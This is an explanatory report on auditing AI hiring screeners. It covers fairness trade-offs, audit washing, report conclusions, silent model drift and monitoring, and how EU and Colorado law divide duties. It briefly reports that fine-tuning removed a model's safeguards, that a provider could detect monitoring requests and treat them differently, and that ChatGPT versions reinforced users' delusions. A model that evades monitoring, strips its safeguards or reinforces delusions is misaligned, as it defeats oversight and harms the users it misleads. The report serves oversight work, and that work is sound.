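| Share of non-reoffenders it wrongly labels | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

In both groups, 80% of the people labelled reoffend, and the tool labels the same share of reoffenders. Yet among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be labelled as those in group B. To make those risks equal, the tool could wrongly label 16 people in group B instead of four. But then only half of the people it labelled in group B would reoffend, compared with 80% in group A.

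The conflict follows from how the quantities depend on one another. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels, and *v* the share of labelled people who reoffend. The tool correctly labels a fraction *pt* of the group and wrongly labels *pt*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing the second figure by the share who do not reoffend gives the false alarm rate:

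*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If two groups have the same *t* and *v* but different *p*, then *f* must also differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm or never correctly flags anyone.

The same problem arises in hiring. Suppose 50% of one group of applicants and 20% of another meet a job's requirements. A screener that made no mistakes would have an impact ratio of 0.40, half the guideline of 0.80. To meet the guideline without changing who applies or what the job requires, it would have to reject qualified people in the first group or advance unqualified people in the second.

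Accuracy is still not a neutral choice, because the base rates may themselves be unfair. Researchers count reoffending from records of arrests and charges, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. An employer may demand ten years of unbroken experience for a job that someone could learn in one year. An auditor who accepts that requirement will find fewer qualified women and may conclude that the low ratio is justified.

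Somebody therefore has to choose the measure, since it can't be settled by mathematics. In the invented example, that should be the employer's managers, because they decide whom to hire. They should record their reasons before they see any results, so that they can't pick the measure on which the screener looks best. The law limits their options. For example, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to set different cut-off scores for men and women on employment tests. The auditor should also report how the screener does on the main measures that the managers rejected. The managers have to defend their choice to applicants, regulators and courts. In Local Law 144, New York's City Council chose a measure but set no minimum, so nobody has to explain under that law why a ratio of 0.70 is acceptable.

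### What ratios leave out

A screener that scored applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1.00, but it would be useless, and applicants would have good reason to object to it. Other ethical claims need their own tests.

| Claim about the invented screener | What the auditor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It respects privacy | Which data it collects, who can open the files and whether old ones really disappear | Whether the employer should collect the data at all |
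| It explains its decisions | Whether changing the stated reason in a CV changes the score | Whether the explanation helps the applicant |
| Applicants can contest a score | How long test appeals take and how often a reviewer corrects a planted mistake | How many people never appeal because they don't know they can |
| It is worth using | Whether high scorers do better at the job, compared with a simpler method | Whether software should judge people for this purpose |

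New York's law does little on these points. Employers must tell applicants how to ask for an alternative selection process, but the city's rules do not require employers to offer one. An applicant can therefore learn that software will score the application, ask for a person to read it instead, and be refused. According to Cunningham and Witt, earlier versions of Connecticut's bill would have required employers to give the core reasons for an adverse decision, but the final law does not. The EU AI Act goes further and entitles people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them.

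The claim that a system should exist at all is the hardest for an auditor to assess. Suppose a vendor of hiring software adds a feature that rates applicants' honesty from their facial expressions. The auditor could show that it rates men and women alike and keeps their videos secure. If there is no good evidence that facial expressions reveal honesty, those results don't justify using the feature, and an auditor who reports them without saying so makes it look legitimate. The auditor can report that the evidence is missing, but only the vendor, the employer or a legislature can decide to drop the feature.

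### Consulting the people affected

Auditors who choose tests on their own may miss what matters most to applicants. New York consulted widely on its rules, holding public hearings and meeting with auditors, business groups and civil rights advocates. Even so, Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Lara Groves and others showing that industry lobbying shaped both the definition of the tools covered and the omission of disability, age and pregnancy. Employers and vendors have lawyers and trade associations to write comments for them, which job applicants usually lack.

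Auditors can seek out such people. The students in the New York study did part of this work by acting as job seekers. They clicked through an average of about 19 pages looking for an audit report and often did not find one, which shows that a public document can still be of no use to applicants. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, designed an assessment in 2022 for developers who want to use a collection of medical images from the health service. Patients and members of the public discuss the project with the developers in a workshop before a committee decides on access. EU data protection law also requires organisations to seek the views of the people affected, where appropriate, when they assess high-risk uses of personal data.

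In the invented example, the auditor could pay a dozen past applicants to attend a meeting, including people whom the employer rejected, people with disabilities and people who had taken career breaks. They should meet before anyone chooses the criteria. If several applicants say that they most want a chance to correct dates that the software misread, the auditor can add a test of how the employer handles corrections. A dozen people can't represent thousands of applicants, and the employer may ignore them. The auditor should therefore publish their requests and list which ones the employer refused, so that others can ask why.

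### Audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a system look better checked than it is. Gerchick and colleagues found examples in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based only on test data, displayed every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result.

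Defenders of mandatory audits can reply that outsiders know about these faults because the law made employers publish the results. Before 2023, almost nobody outside the companies had impact ratios for commercial hiring tools. By late 2024, anyone could download the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues had compiled. Audit firms have also learned from doing the audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) drew on this work to identify weaknesses in the law's data requirements, the groups it covers and its ratios. They run and work for Eticas, which sells software for complying with the law, so their criticism does not come from opponents of auditing.

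The reply is a better argument for publishing audits than for the audits themselves. Nobody has shown that Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues argue that its design makes this impossible to establish. The charge of audit washing is strongest where employers can keep unfavourable audits private, because the public will then see mostly flattering ones. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all on a public website with the tool's version number. Employers could then no longer replace an unfavourable audit unnoticed. They could still decide that the law does not cover their screeners, so the city would also have to take that decision away from them.

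## Reporting the result and keeping it valid as the system changes

An auditor who has tested the invented screener knows much more about it than the employer will read. The report must contain enough for the employer to decide whether to use the screener now and to recognise later when the conclusion is out of date.

### What the report should contain

The IAASB requires the auditor to state the criteria, the level of assurance, a summary of the work and any significant limits on the measurements, and to sign and date the report. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors of frontier developers to explain every exclusion, such as a refusal of access, and to give enough of their reasoning for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. Ghanem and Al-Bander would add the auditor's track record, if anyone has measured it, including how often the auditor's methods raise a false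 alarm.

For the invented screener, the main entries might read as follows.

| Part of the report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Scoring of nursing applications with the employer's version and cut-off. Interview booking is excluded because the vendor withheld its email logs. |
| Criteria | No more than 5% of qualified applicants wrongly score below the cut-off, overall or for any type of file |
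| Level of assurance | Reasonable for scoring, limited for the approval of updates |
| Methods | CVs from 1,000 applicants whom recruiters judged to be qualified |
| Findings | 9 errors among 900 typed CVs (1%) and 21 among 100 scanned ones (21%) |
| Limits | Too few applicants trained abroad to judge them separately |
| Vendor's response | Disputes four of the recruiters' judgements and will improve its handling of scans by June |

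The auditor should report the most material findings first, meaning those most likely to change a reader's decision. The result for scans is material because the employer might respond by having recruiters read every scanned CV, whereas an outdated screenshot in the user manual is not. Even a single unapproved update could be material if it changed how the screener treats career breaks. Small faults can also be material in combination, so the IAASB requires auditors to consider them individually and together. For example, three faults that each reject a different 2% of qualified applicants would together break the 5% limit.

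Materiality also depends on the reader. A fault that affects only the few applicants who submit CVs in Braille may not change the employer's decision to buy, but it matters a great deal to those applicants. The auditor should therefore state whose decisions the ranking is meant to inform.

### Clean, qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

Accountants use four kinds of conclusion, which would suit AI audits too.

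| Conclusion | When the auditor gives it | Invented wording |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material failure | "The screener meets the criteria in all material respects." |
| Qualified | A failure or a gap in the evidence is material but limited | "Except for scanned CVs, the screener meets the criteria." |
| Adverse | The evidence shows a failure that is material and pervasive | "The screener does not meet the criteria." |
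| Disclaimed | Missing evidence could conceal a failure that is material and pervasive | "We do not express a conclusion." |

Under IRBA's standard for financial audits, *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, an effect can be pervasive because it extends beyond specific items or because the items it affects make up a substantial proportion of the whole. Scans account for a tenth of the invented employer's applications, so a qualified conclusion is reasonable. If most applicants sent scans, the same fault would justify an adverse conclusion.

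A disclaimer sounds milder than an adverse conclusion, which could tempt a company with something to hide to withhold evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that if a frontier developer refuses access without good reason, the auditor should go further than a disclaimer and draw an adverse inference.

Readers also need to check whether a clean conclusion is about the system or about the vendor's statement describing it. Suppose the vendor's statement admits that the screener fails on scans. If the contract requires the auditor to judge the statement rather than the screener, the IAASB allows a clean conclusion because the statement is accurate. The auditor must add a paragraph drawing attention to the failure, but a reader who stops at the conclusion will miss it.

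### Who sees the full text

Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and relevant executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Without that confirmation, the invented vendor could publish the error rate for typed CVs and leave out its other results. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions.

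This arrangement needs adjusting for the hiring example because the employer, though outside the vendor's company, can't use the report properly without the detailed results. It should get the full text under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor could black out its exact instructions to the model, as long as the auditor describes what the blacked-out passages concern. Applicants need a short public page with the version tested, the date, the error rates and a way to contest a score.

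### How a true report becomes false

A standard assurance report describes a subject up to the date on the report. Under the IAASB's standard, auditors must consider relevant events up to that date, including an update released between testing and signing. They have no duty to keep testing afterwards, so an ordinary update released the following week is a new event that nobody has to test under this standard. But they must respond if they later learn of a fact that might have changed the report had they known it at the time, for instance that the vendor had given them a special version of the system.

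| Change | Invented example | What it could overturn |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor moves to the model developer's latest release | Almost any result about scores |
| New instructions or tools | The vendor tells the screener to favour recent experience | Results for people with career breaks |
| New data | The screener starts checking a register of nurses that has gaps | Accuracy for nurses trained abroad |
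| New population | The employer begins recruiting in Poland | Error rates and comparisons between groups |
| New use | Managers use the scores to set starting pay | Everything, because nobody tested the scores for that purpose |

The vendor may not know about a new population or use, because its software stays the same. Only the employer can report those changes.

Changing a product's instructions can change its behaviour even when the underlying model stays the same. In three incidents in 2025, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, got a version with altered instructions. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

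### Measured changes behind a familiar name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early measurement of how a model's behavior changes between versions. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version answered "not prime" almost every time, so its accuracy was only slightly better than chance. GPT-3.5 improved over the same period, from 49.6% to 76.2%. Customers could tell the two GPT-4 versions apart by their dates, but both were called GPT-4.

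In a more recent case, test results changed while the model's name stayed the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how ChatGPT responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They compared their own tests from October 2025 with tests that another project ran in August. Both used the same 14 opening messages and the same model name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing a delusion were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back, but by October the ratio had reversed.

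Fourteen conversations are a small sample, and differences between the two projects could have contributed to the result. But an older model, GPT-4o, behaved about the same in both sets of tests, which makes that explanation less likely. Customers can tell from the word "latest" that the name may point to a new version. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through OpenAI's programming interface as on the ChatGPT website. An auditor should therefore test a system through the same route its users take.

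Chauvin and colleagues looked for undisclosed changes on a larger scale. Every hour, the researchers sent each service the letter "x", asked for a single token (a word or part of a word) in reply and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because other customers' requests affect the calculation. The researchers therefore averaged 24 readings for each token and compared them with the next 24:

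*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the averages for token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of tokens. A large *S* suggests that something has changed, but it doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters to users.

The researchers watched 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a service would have a 42% chance of going a year without one (e^−0.86). Rates varied widely between providers. OpenAI's 19 services showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 per service per year. No provider confirmed a change. Of the four the researchers contacted, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

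### Conditions, expiry and monitoring

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. Auditors should also define in advance which changes are material, so that any such change automatically flags or downgrades the conclusion until someone reviews it.

A condition is useful only if somebody can check it. The auditor should therefore write "the screener uses the model version dated 14 January" rather than "the screener has not changed significantly", because people can disagree about which changes are significant. The auditor should also name the hosting company, because *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) found large differences in stability between providers offering the same named model. Other conditions could specify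 the vendor's instructions, the employer's cut-off and the jobs for which the employer uses the scores, and an expiry date would cover changes that nobody thought to list.

Different parts of an organisation change at different speeds, so Brundage and colleagues propose checking them at different intervals. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the system's behaviour and settings. Readers would need a way to learn that a report had lapsed, since a downloaded copy doesn't update itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker, run by an oversight body, that lists each company's latest audit conclusions.

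Under AIUC-1, AI agents are retested quarterly, which is more often than an annual audit but less often than continuous monitoring. Desai presents this retesting as a way to keep up with evolving risks. The table compares how long a silent change could go unnoticed, assuming that the change is equally likely to happen on any day and that the next test detects it.

| Type of check | Time before anyone notices |
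|---|---|
| Annual audit | Six months on average, twelve at most |
| Quarterly retest | About six weeks on average, three months at most |
| Review after an announced change | No delay if somebody announces it, otherwise until the next scheduled check |
| Hourly automated monitoring | About a day, if the change affects what the software measures |

Quarterly tests would clearly improve on annual ones for the invented screener. But GPT-5's behaviour reversed in under two months, so a fault could still go unnoticed for most of a hiring season. Quarterly tests work better alongside a duty to report planned changes than in place of one.

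### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical-device makers face a similar problem, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device in a particular form, but its maker may want to keep improving the AI inside it. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker can include a plan for future changes in its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again for each one.

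The plan describes the permitted changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. According to FDA Law Blog (2025), the FDA recommends a "limited number" of changes, specific enough for the maker to verify, with details such as their timing and anything users must do. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA's guidance also explains which modifications still need a new submission.

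Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has gone through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device. The developers tested it on a locked set of cases, with no patient appearing in both the training and test data. They also had to show that it was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

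It helps to require that each update be compared with both a fixed target and the previous version. If a plan only limited each version to being one percentage point less accurate than the last, five updates could each pass and still leave the device five points less accurate than the one the regulator authorised. A fixed target prevents that gradual decline, while comparison with the previous version catches a sudden drop even when the new version still meets the target.

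Most device makers have not adopted these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%.

The invented vendor and its auditor could write a similar plan. It might permit a newer version of the same model or support for another file format, provided the screener passes agreed tests. Rating applicants from video would need a new audit. The plan would be weaker than a medical one in two respects. The vendor does not control the model and can't describe in advance how the next version will differ, so the plan has to rely more on the tests. There is also no regulator to approve the plan, so the employer should approve it before signing the contract. Under EU law, a changed system needs a new assessment if the change is a "substantial modification".

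### One model update, step by step

Suppose that on 1 June the model developer announces a new version and says it will retire the old one on 31 August. The vendor wants to switch. The auditor checks which findings in the old report still hold.

| Finding in the old report | Effect of the update | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers approve updates before release | Survives | Checks the approval of this update too |
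| Typed CVs meet the 5% limit and scans do not | Lapses | Reruns the same 1,000 CVs on both versions |
| Changing an applicant's name does not affect the score | Lapses | Reruns pairs of CVs that differ only in the name |
| Only authorised staff can open applicants' files | Survives if the data stays in the same place | Checks where the new version runs |
| Recruiters notice most wrong scores | Uncertain | Repeats the test if the new summaries read differently |

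Rerunning the CVs gives these invented results.

| Type of CV | Errors, old version | Newly wrong | Newly right | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed (900) | 9 | 34 | 4 | 39 |
| Scanned (100) | 21 | 2 | 18 | 5 |
| All (1,000) | 30 | 36 | 22 | 44 |

The two versions disagree on 58 applicants, or 5.8%. That alone proves little, because a model can disagree with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues found the same version giving a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when they asked again. But random disagreements should go both ways about equally often. McNemar's test checks whether they do. If *b* applicants are newly wrong and *c* are newly right, the statistic is

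(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For all 1,000 applicants it is only 2.9, so an auditor who looked no further might report no clear change. For typed CVs it is 22.1, and for scans 11.3. The new version is much better at reading scans and worse at typed CVs, and the two effects partly cancel out.

The old conclusion no longer holds for either typed CVs or scans. The error rate for typed CVs has risen from 1% to 4.3%, with a 95% upper bound of about 5.6%, so the auditor can no longer be confident that it meets the limit. The error rate for scans has fallen to 5%, but with only 100 cases the true rate could be about twice that.

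The fairness tests need rerunning because bias can change direction between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for names associated with white or Black Americans. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applications with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. If about 5% of pairs get different decisions, an auditor needs roughly 1,000 pairs for a good chance of detecting a 2.12-point gap, but about 10,000 for a 0.61-point gap. Software can generate and score these pairs cheaply because nobody has to judge which candidate is better.

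The contracts should specify who tells whom:

1. The vendor notifies the employer and the auditor within five working days of the model developer's announcement.
2. The vendor installs the new version in a separate copy, while real applications stay on the old one.
3. The auditor sends the test results to the vendor and the employer at the same time.
4. If the new version passes, the auditor issues a dated supplement that names it. If it fails, the vendor revises its instructions and the auditor tests again.
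5. If no version has passed by 31 August, the old report lapses. The vendor removes it from its website, and the employer has recruiters read every application themselves.

The employer can also run its own tests before accepting an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that organisations treat new model versions like any other software they depend on, which engineers normally test and explicitly adopt.

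The lapsed report should stay in an archive. An applicant whom the employer rejected in May might need it to find out how the screener worked then. If the auditor learns that the report was wrong when issued, the auditor should withdraw it and tell everyone who received it.

A silent change also affects people who have already applied. Suppose monitoring software raises an alarm on 10 July and tests confirm that the model changed on 7 July. The employer should then have recruiters reread every application rejected since the change. To do that, it needs a record of which applications the screener scored and when.

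### The costs of watching continuously

Detecting a change in an AI system can be cheap. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their hourly check would cost $0.14 a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. An earlier project that ran fuller tests on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The hourly check works only if the provider reveals the model's output probabilities, which 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and treat them differently.

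Finding out whether a change matters takes more work. The auditor can reuse the 1,000 CVs after a model update, but a new population requires new cases and more of the recruiters' time. It makes sense to run the easier check constantly and the full tests only after an alarm or an announced change.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An hourly test that wrongly signals a change 5% of the time would do so about 438 times a year, and the vendor's staff would soon ignore it. Chauvin and colleagues therefore raised an alarm only when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Such a strict threshold will miss smaller changes, and the researchers could not measure how many without the providers' records. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting, but acknowledge that nobody yet agrees on how large a change should trigger a new review.

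Daily monitoring can also compromise the auditor's independence. Suppose the auditor notices a rise in errors and tells the vendor to return to the previous version. The vendor complies, and soon its engineers ask the auditor before every release. The auditor is now helping to run the screener and will later have to judge decisions it helped make. California bans auditors from evaluating controls they helped to run, which could rule out this arrangement there.

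The vendor should therefore run the monitoring as one of its own controls. The auditor can check that the monitoring works by secretly switching a test copy of the screener to a different model and seeing whether the alarm goes off. If the auditor also keeps an independent monitor, the parties should agree on its thresholds in advance and have every alarm go to the vendor and the employer at once. The auditor can then report that error rates have passed the limit, and leave the vendor to decide how to fix the screener and the employer to decide whether to keep using it.

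## Dividing duties among developer, deployer and user

An auditor can report that the hypothetical screener rejects too many qualified applicants but cannot decide who should have prevented it. The employer may blame the vendor, the vendor may blame the company that built the underlying model, and all three may blame the recruiter who clicked "reject". Unless they have agreed on their duties beforehand, an applicant who complains may get several plausible excuses without learning who is responsible.

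### Why responsibility slips away

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for all of it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computers in 1996, as Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) recount in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. Teams and organisations write software, often with components from elsewhere, so one person is rarely responsible for a failure. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers had made errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safety locks found on earlier models, and operators had grown used to error messages that nobody explained.

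The usual objection is that sharing responsibility does not remove it. If five people push a car off a cliff, each is to blame even though none could have done it alone. An organisation can also answer for what its staff do collectively. A review in the legal journal Jotwell of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the problem has prompted arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. This works well within one company, but in the hiring example three companies contribute, and somebody still has to decide which of them should have acted.

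In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". To be responsible for what a machine does, a person must be able to foresee its behaviour and influence it. A machine that keeps learning in use can change its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can foresee or influence its behaviour. If the machine then causes harm, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

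But people can be responsible for releasing something they know to be unpredictable. The vendor in the invented example can't predict every CV's score, but it can measure how often the screener is wrong, and the employer can decide not to use it. The screener also doesn't learn between updates, so somebody chose to release each version. The only gap in responsibility is then for harms that no reasonable test would have revealed. Blaming anyone for those may be unfair, though the law could still make a company pay.

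When an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares these human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water drain from the reactor. With no direct reading of the reactor's water level, the operators relied on that of another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and the control room's designers had left out the reading the operators needed.

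Elish grants that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and some operators elsewhere deserve more blame than they do. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone and also faulted Uber's safety culture. The driver and Uber can both be at fault, because blaming the company does not excuse the driver. Elish's cases show how blame can be misplaced but not how often that happens.

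Cobbe and colleagues argue that supply chains make all of this harder. A company may build its product from services that other companies continue to run and change, and may know little about firms even one or two steps away. They call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of language models, where each company in a chain can add its own system prompt (standing instructions to the model) but can see only the instructions it wrote. The invented vendor might tell the model to reward detailed answers, unaware that the model developer has told it to distrust unusually polished text. Together, those instructions could penalise careful applicants, though neither company intended this.

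*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies probably keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and that they may create risks without knowing it or only when their products interact.

However, limited visibility is partly a choice. A buyer can refuse a product whose maker won't explain it, and a legislature can order companies to pass information along. Cobbe and colleagues accept that a single organisation will sometimes be the right one to hold accountable, and they offer no concrete remedy. It is also unclear how opaque most supply chains are, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on who supplies whom as relatively underdeveloped.

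### Four grounds for giving someone a duty

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Control is the most obvious criterion, because it is pointless to order someone to fix what they cannot change. Knowledge matters because a company can't act on a risk it has no way to discover.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose a vendor could spend $100,000 to make its CV-screening software read scanned documents. If it doesn't, its 200 customers will each spend $3,000 a year having recruiters read the scans, for a total of $600,000 a year. On Calabresi's principle, the vendor should bear the cost of the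 fault, which gives it a reason to fix the software.

Duties can also be divided according to who benefits. The screener saves the employer recruiters' time and earns the vendor fees, but applicants gain little from it, so it seems fair that the employer and vendor should bear the losses its mistakes cause.

These grounds often point to different parties.

| Fault in the invented screener | Who controls it | Who is likeliest to notice | Who can prevent the harm most cheaply |
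|---|---|---|---|
| The general-purpose model misreads scans | Model developer | Vendor, from tests across many customers | Vendor, by sending scans to a person |
| The instructions penalise career breaks | Vendor | Employer, from complaints | Vendor |
| The cut-off score excludes most women | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| Recruiters accept scores without reading CVs | Employer, which sets their workload | Recruiters | Employer |

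The cheapest remedy can also be the least fair. A notice telling applicants to submit only typed CVs would cost almost nothing, but it would shift the burden to people who may not own a computer. If every duty fell on the model developer, a single fix to the model might protect the applicants of a thousand employers. But the developer would be accountable for uses it didn't know about, and might forbid customers to use the model for hiring.

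Separating the duty to act from the duty to inform resolves many of these conflicts. Whoever can change a feature should have to repair it, and anyone who learns of a fault should have to report it to that party. If several parties could act, it is sensible to choose among them by cost, provided the burden does not fall on applicants. Who benefits from a safeguard is a better guide to who should fund it than to who should operate it. For example, the vendor may be best placed to investigate a wrong score, while the employer pays part of the cost through its fee.

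### How the EU divides the work

The EU AI Act gives most duties for a high-risk system to its developer, which it calls the "provider". In the hiring example, this is the vendor. The vendor must design the screener so that people can oversee it, build in automatic logging, write instructions for use, complete the conformity assessment, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. The company behind the general-purpose model must give the vendor enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do.

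The employer, as deployer, has fewer duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where it controls the screener's input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor how the screener works, tell applicants that it is using one, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the screener presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities.

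The 2026 amendments kept this basic division. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they also extended the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. That could make the work easier to share, since comparing groups of applicants requires knowing who belongs to which group.

A deployer can become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, in three ways under Article 25:

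- **Rebranding.** The employer puts its own name on the screener. A contract can leave the provider's duties with the vendor in this case.
- **Substantial modification.** The employer makes a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.
- **A new purpose.** The employer takes a system that was not high-risk, such as a general office chatbot, and uses it to rank applicants.

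Raising the invented screener's cut-off from 60 to 70 would not be a substantial modification if the vendor had planned for customers to choose the cut-off and had assessed the range they could choose from. Retraining the screener on the employer's own past hiring decisions probably would be. If so, the vendor would no longer be the provider of that version, but it would generally still have to cooperate and give the employer the information and technical access it needs.

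This follows the principle of control, since the employer made the change, but it may also discourage repairs. An employer that retrains the screener to treat career breaks fairly could become responsible for a conformity assessment, but would keep the lighter duties of a deployer if it left the fault alone. It is usually better to report the fault and have the vendor correct it.

### When modifying a model makes a new provider

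A separate test applies to a company that modifies a general-purpose model rather than an application. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that the company becomes a provider of the model if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and one-third of 10²³ for others. As a provider, the company has duties only for its modification.

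Few companies will come close. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the invented vendor fine-tunes the model on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

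The test is easy to apply, but it measures the effort put into a modification rather than its effect. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. A modifier could therefore make a model far more dangerous without becoming its provider. This weakness matters more when someone publishes a modified model that others then build on than it does in the hiring example, where the vendor is already responsible for the whole screener.

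### Colorado's law after its 2026 changes

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new law omits the duty of care, mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

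Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including hiring. A tool does so if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The invented employer could fall outside New York City's law if it gave the score and an applicant's experience equal weight, but it would still fall under Colorado's. A tool that only summarises applications for a person to read can fall outside Colorado's law, but the screener would be covered because it also produces a score.

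| Duty | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before sale | Developer completes a conformity assessment | None required |
| Information for the deployer | Instructions, including accuracy and known risks | Intended uses, training data categories, known limits, and instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Records | Deployer keeps logs for at least six months | Developer and deployer keep records for at least three years |
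| Human involvement | Deployer assigns trained people with authority to oversee the system | Rejected applicant can ask for a human review, where commercially reasonable |
| Notice to applicants | Deployer tells them it is using the system | Deployer gives notice beforehand and explains an adverse decision within 30 days |

In Colorado, the vendor must also notify the employer, within a reasonable time, of any update likely to materially affect the screener's results. Release notes on a website are enough only if the vendor tells each customer directly that it has published them.

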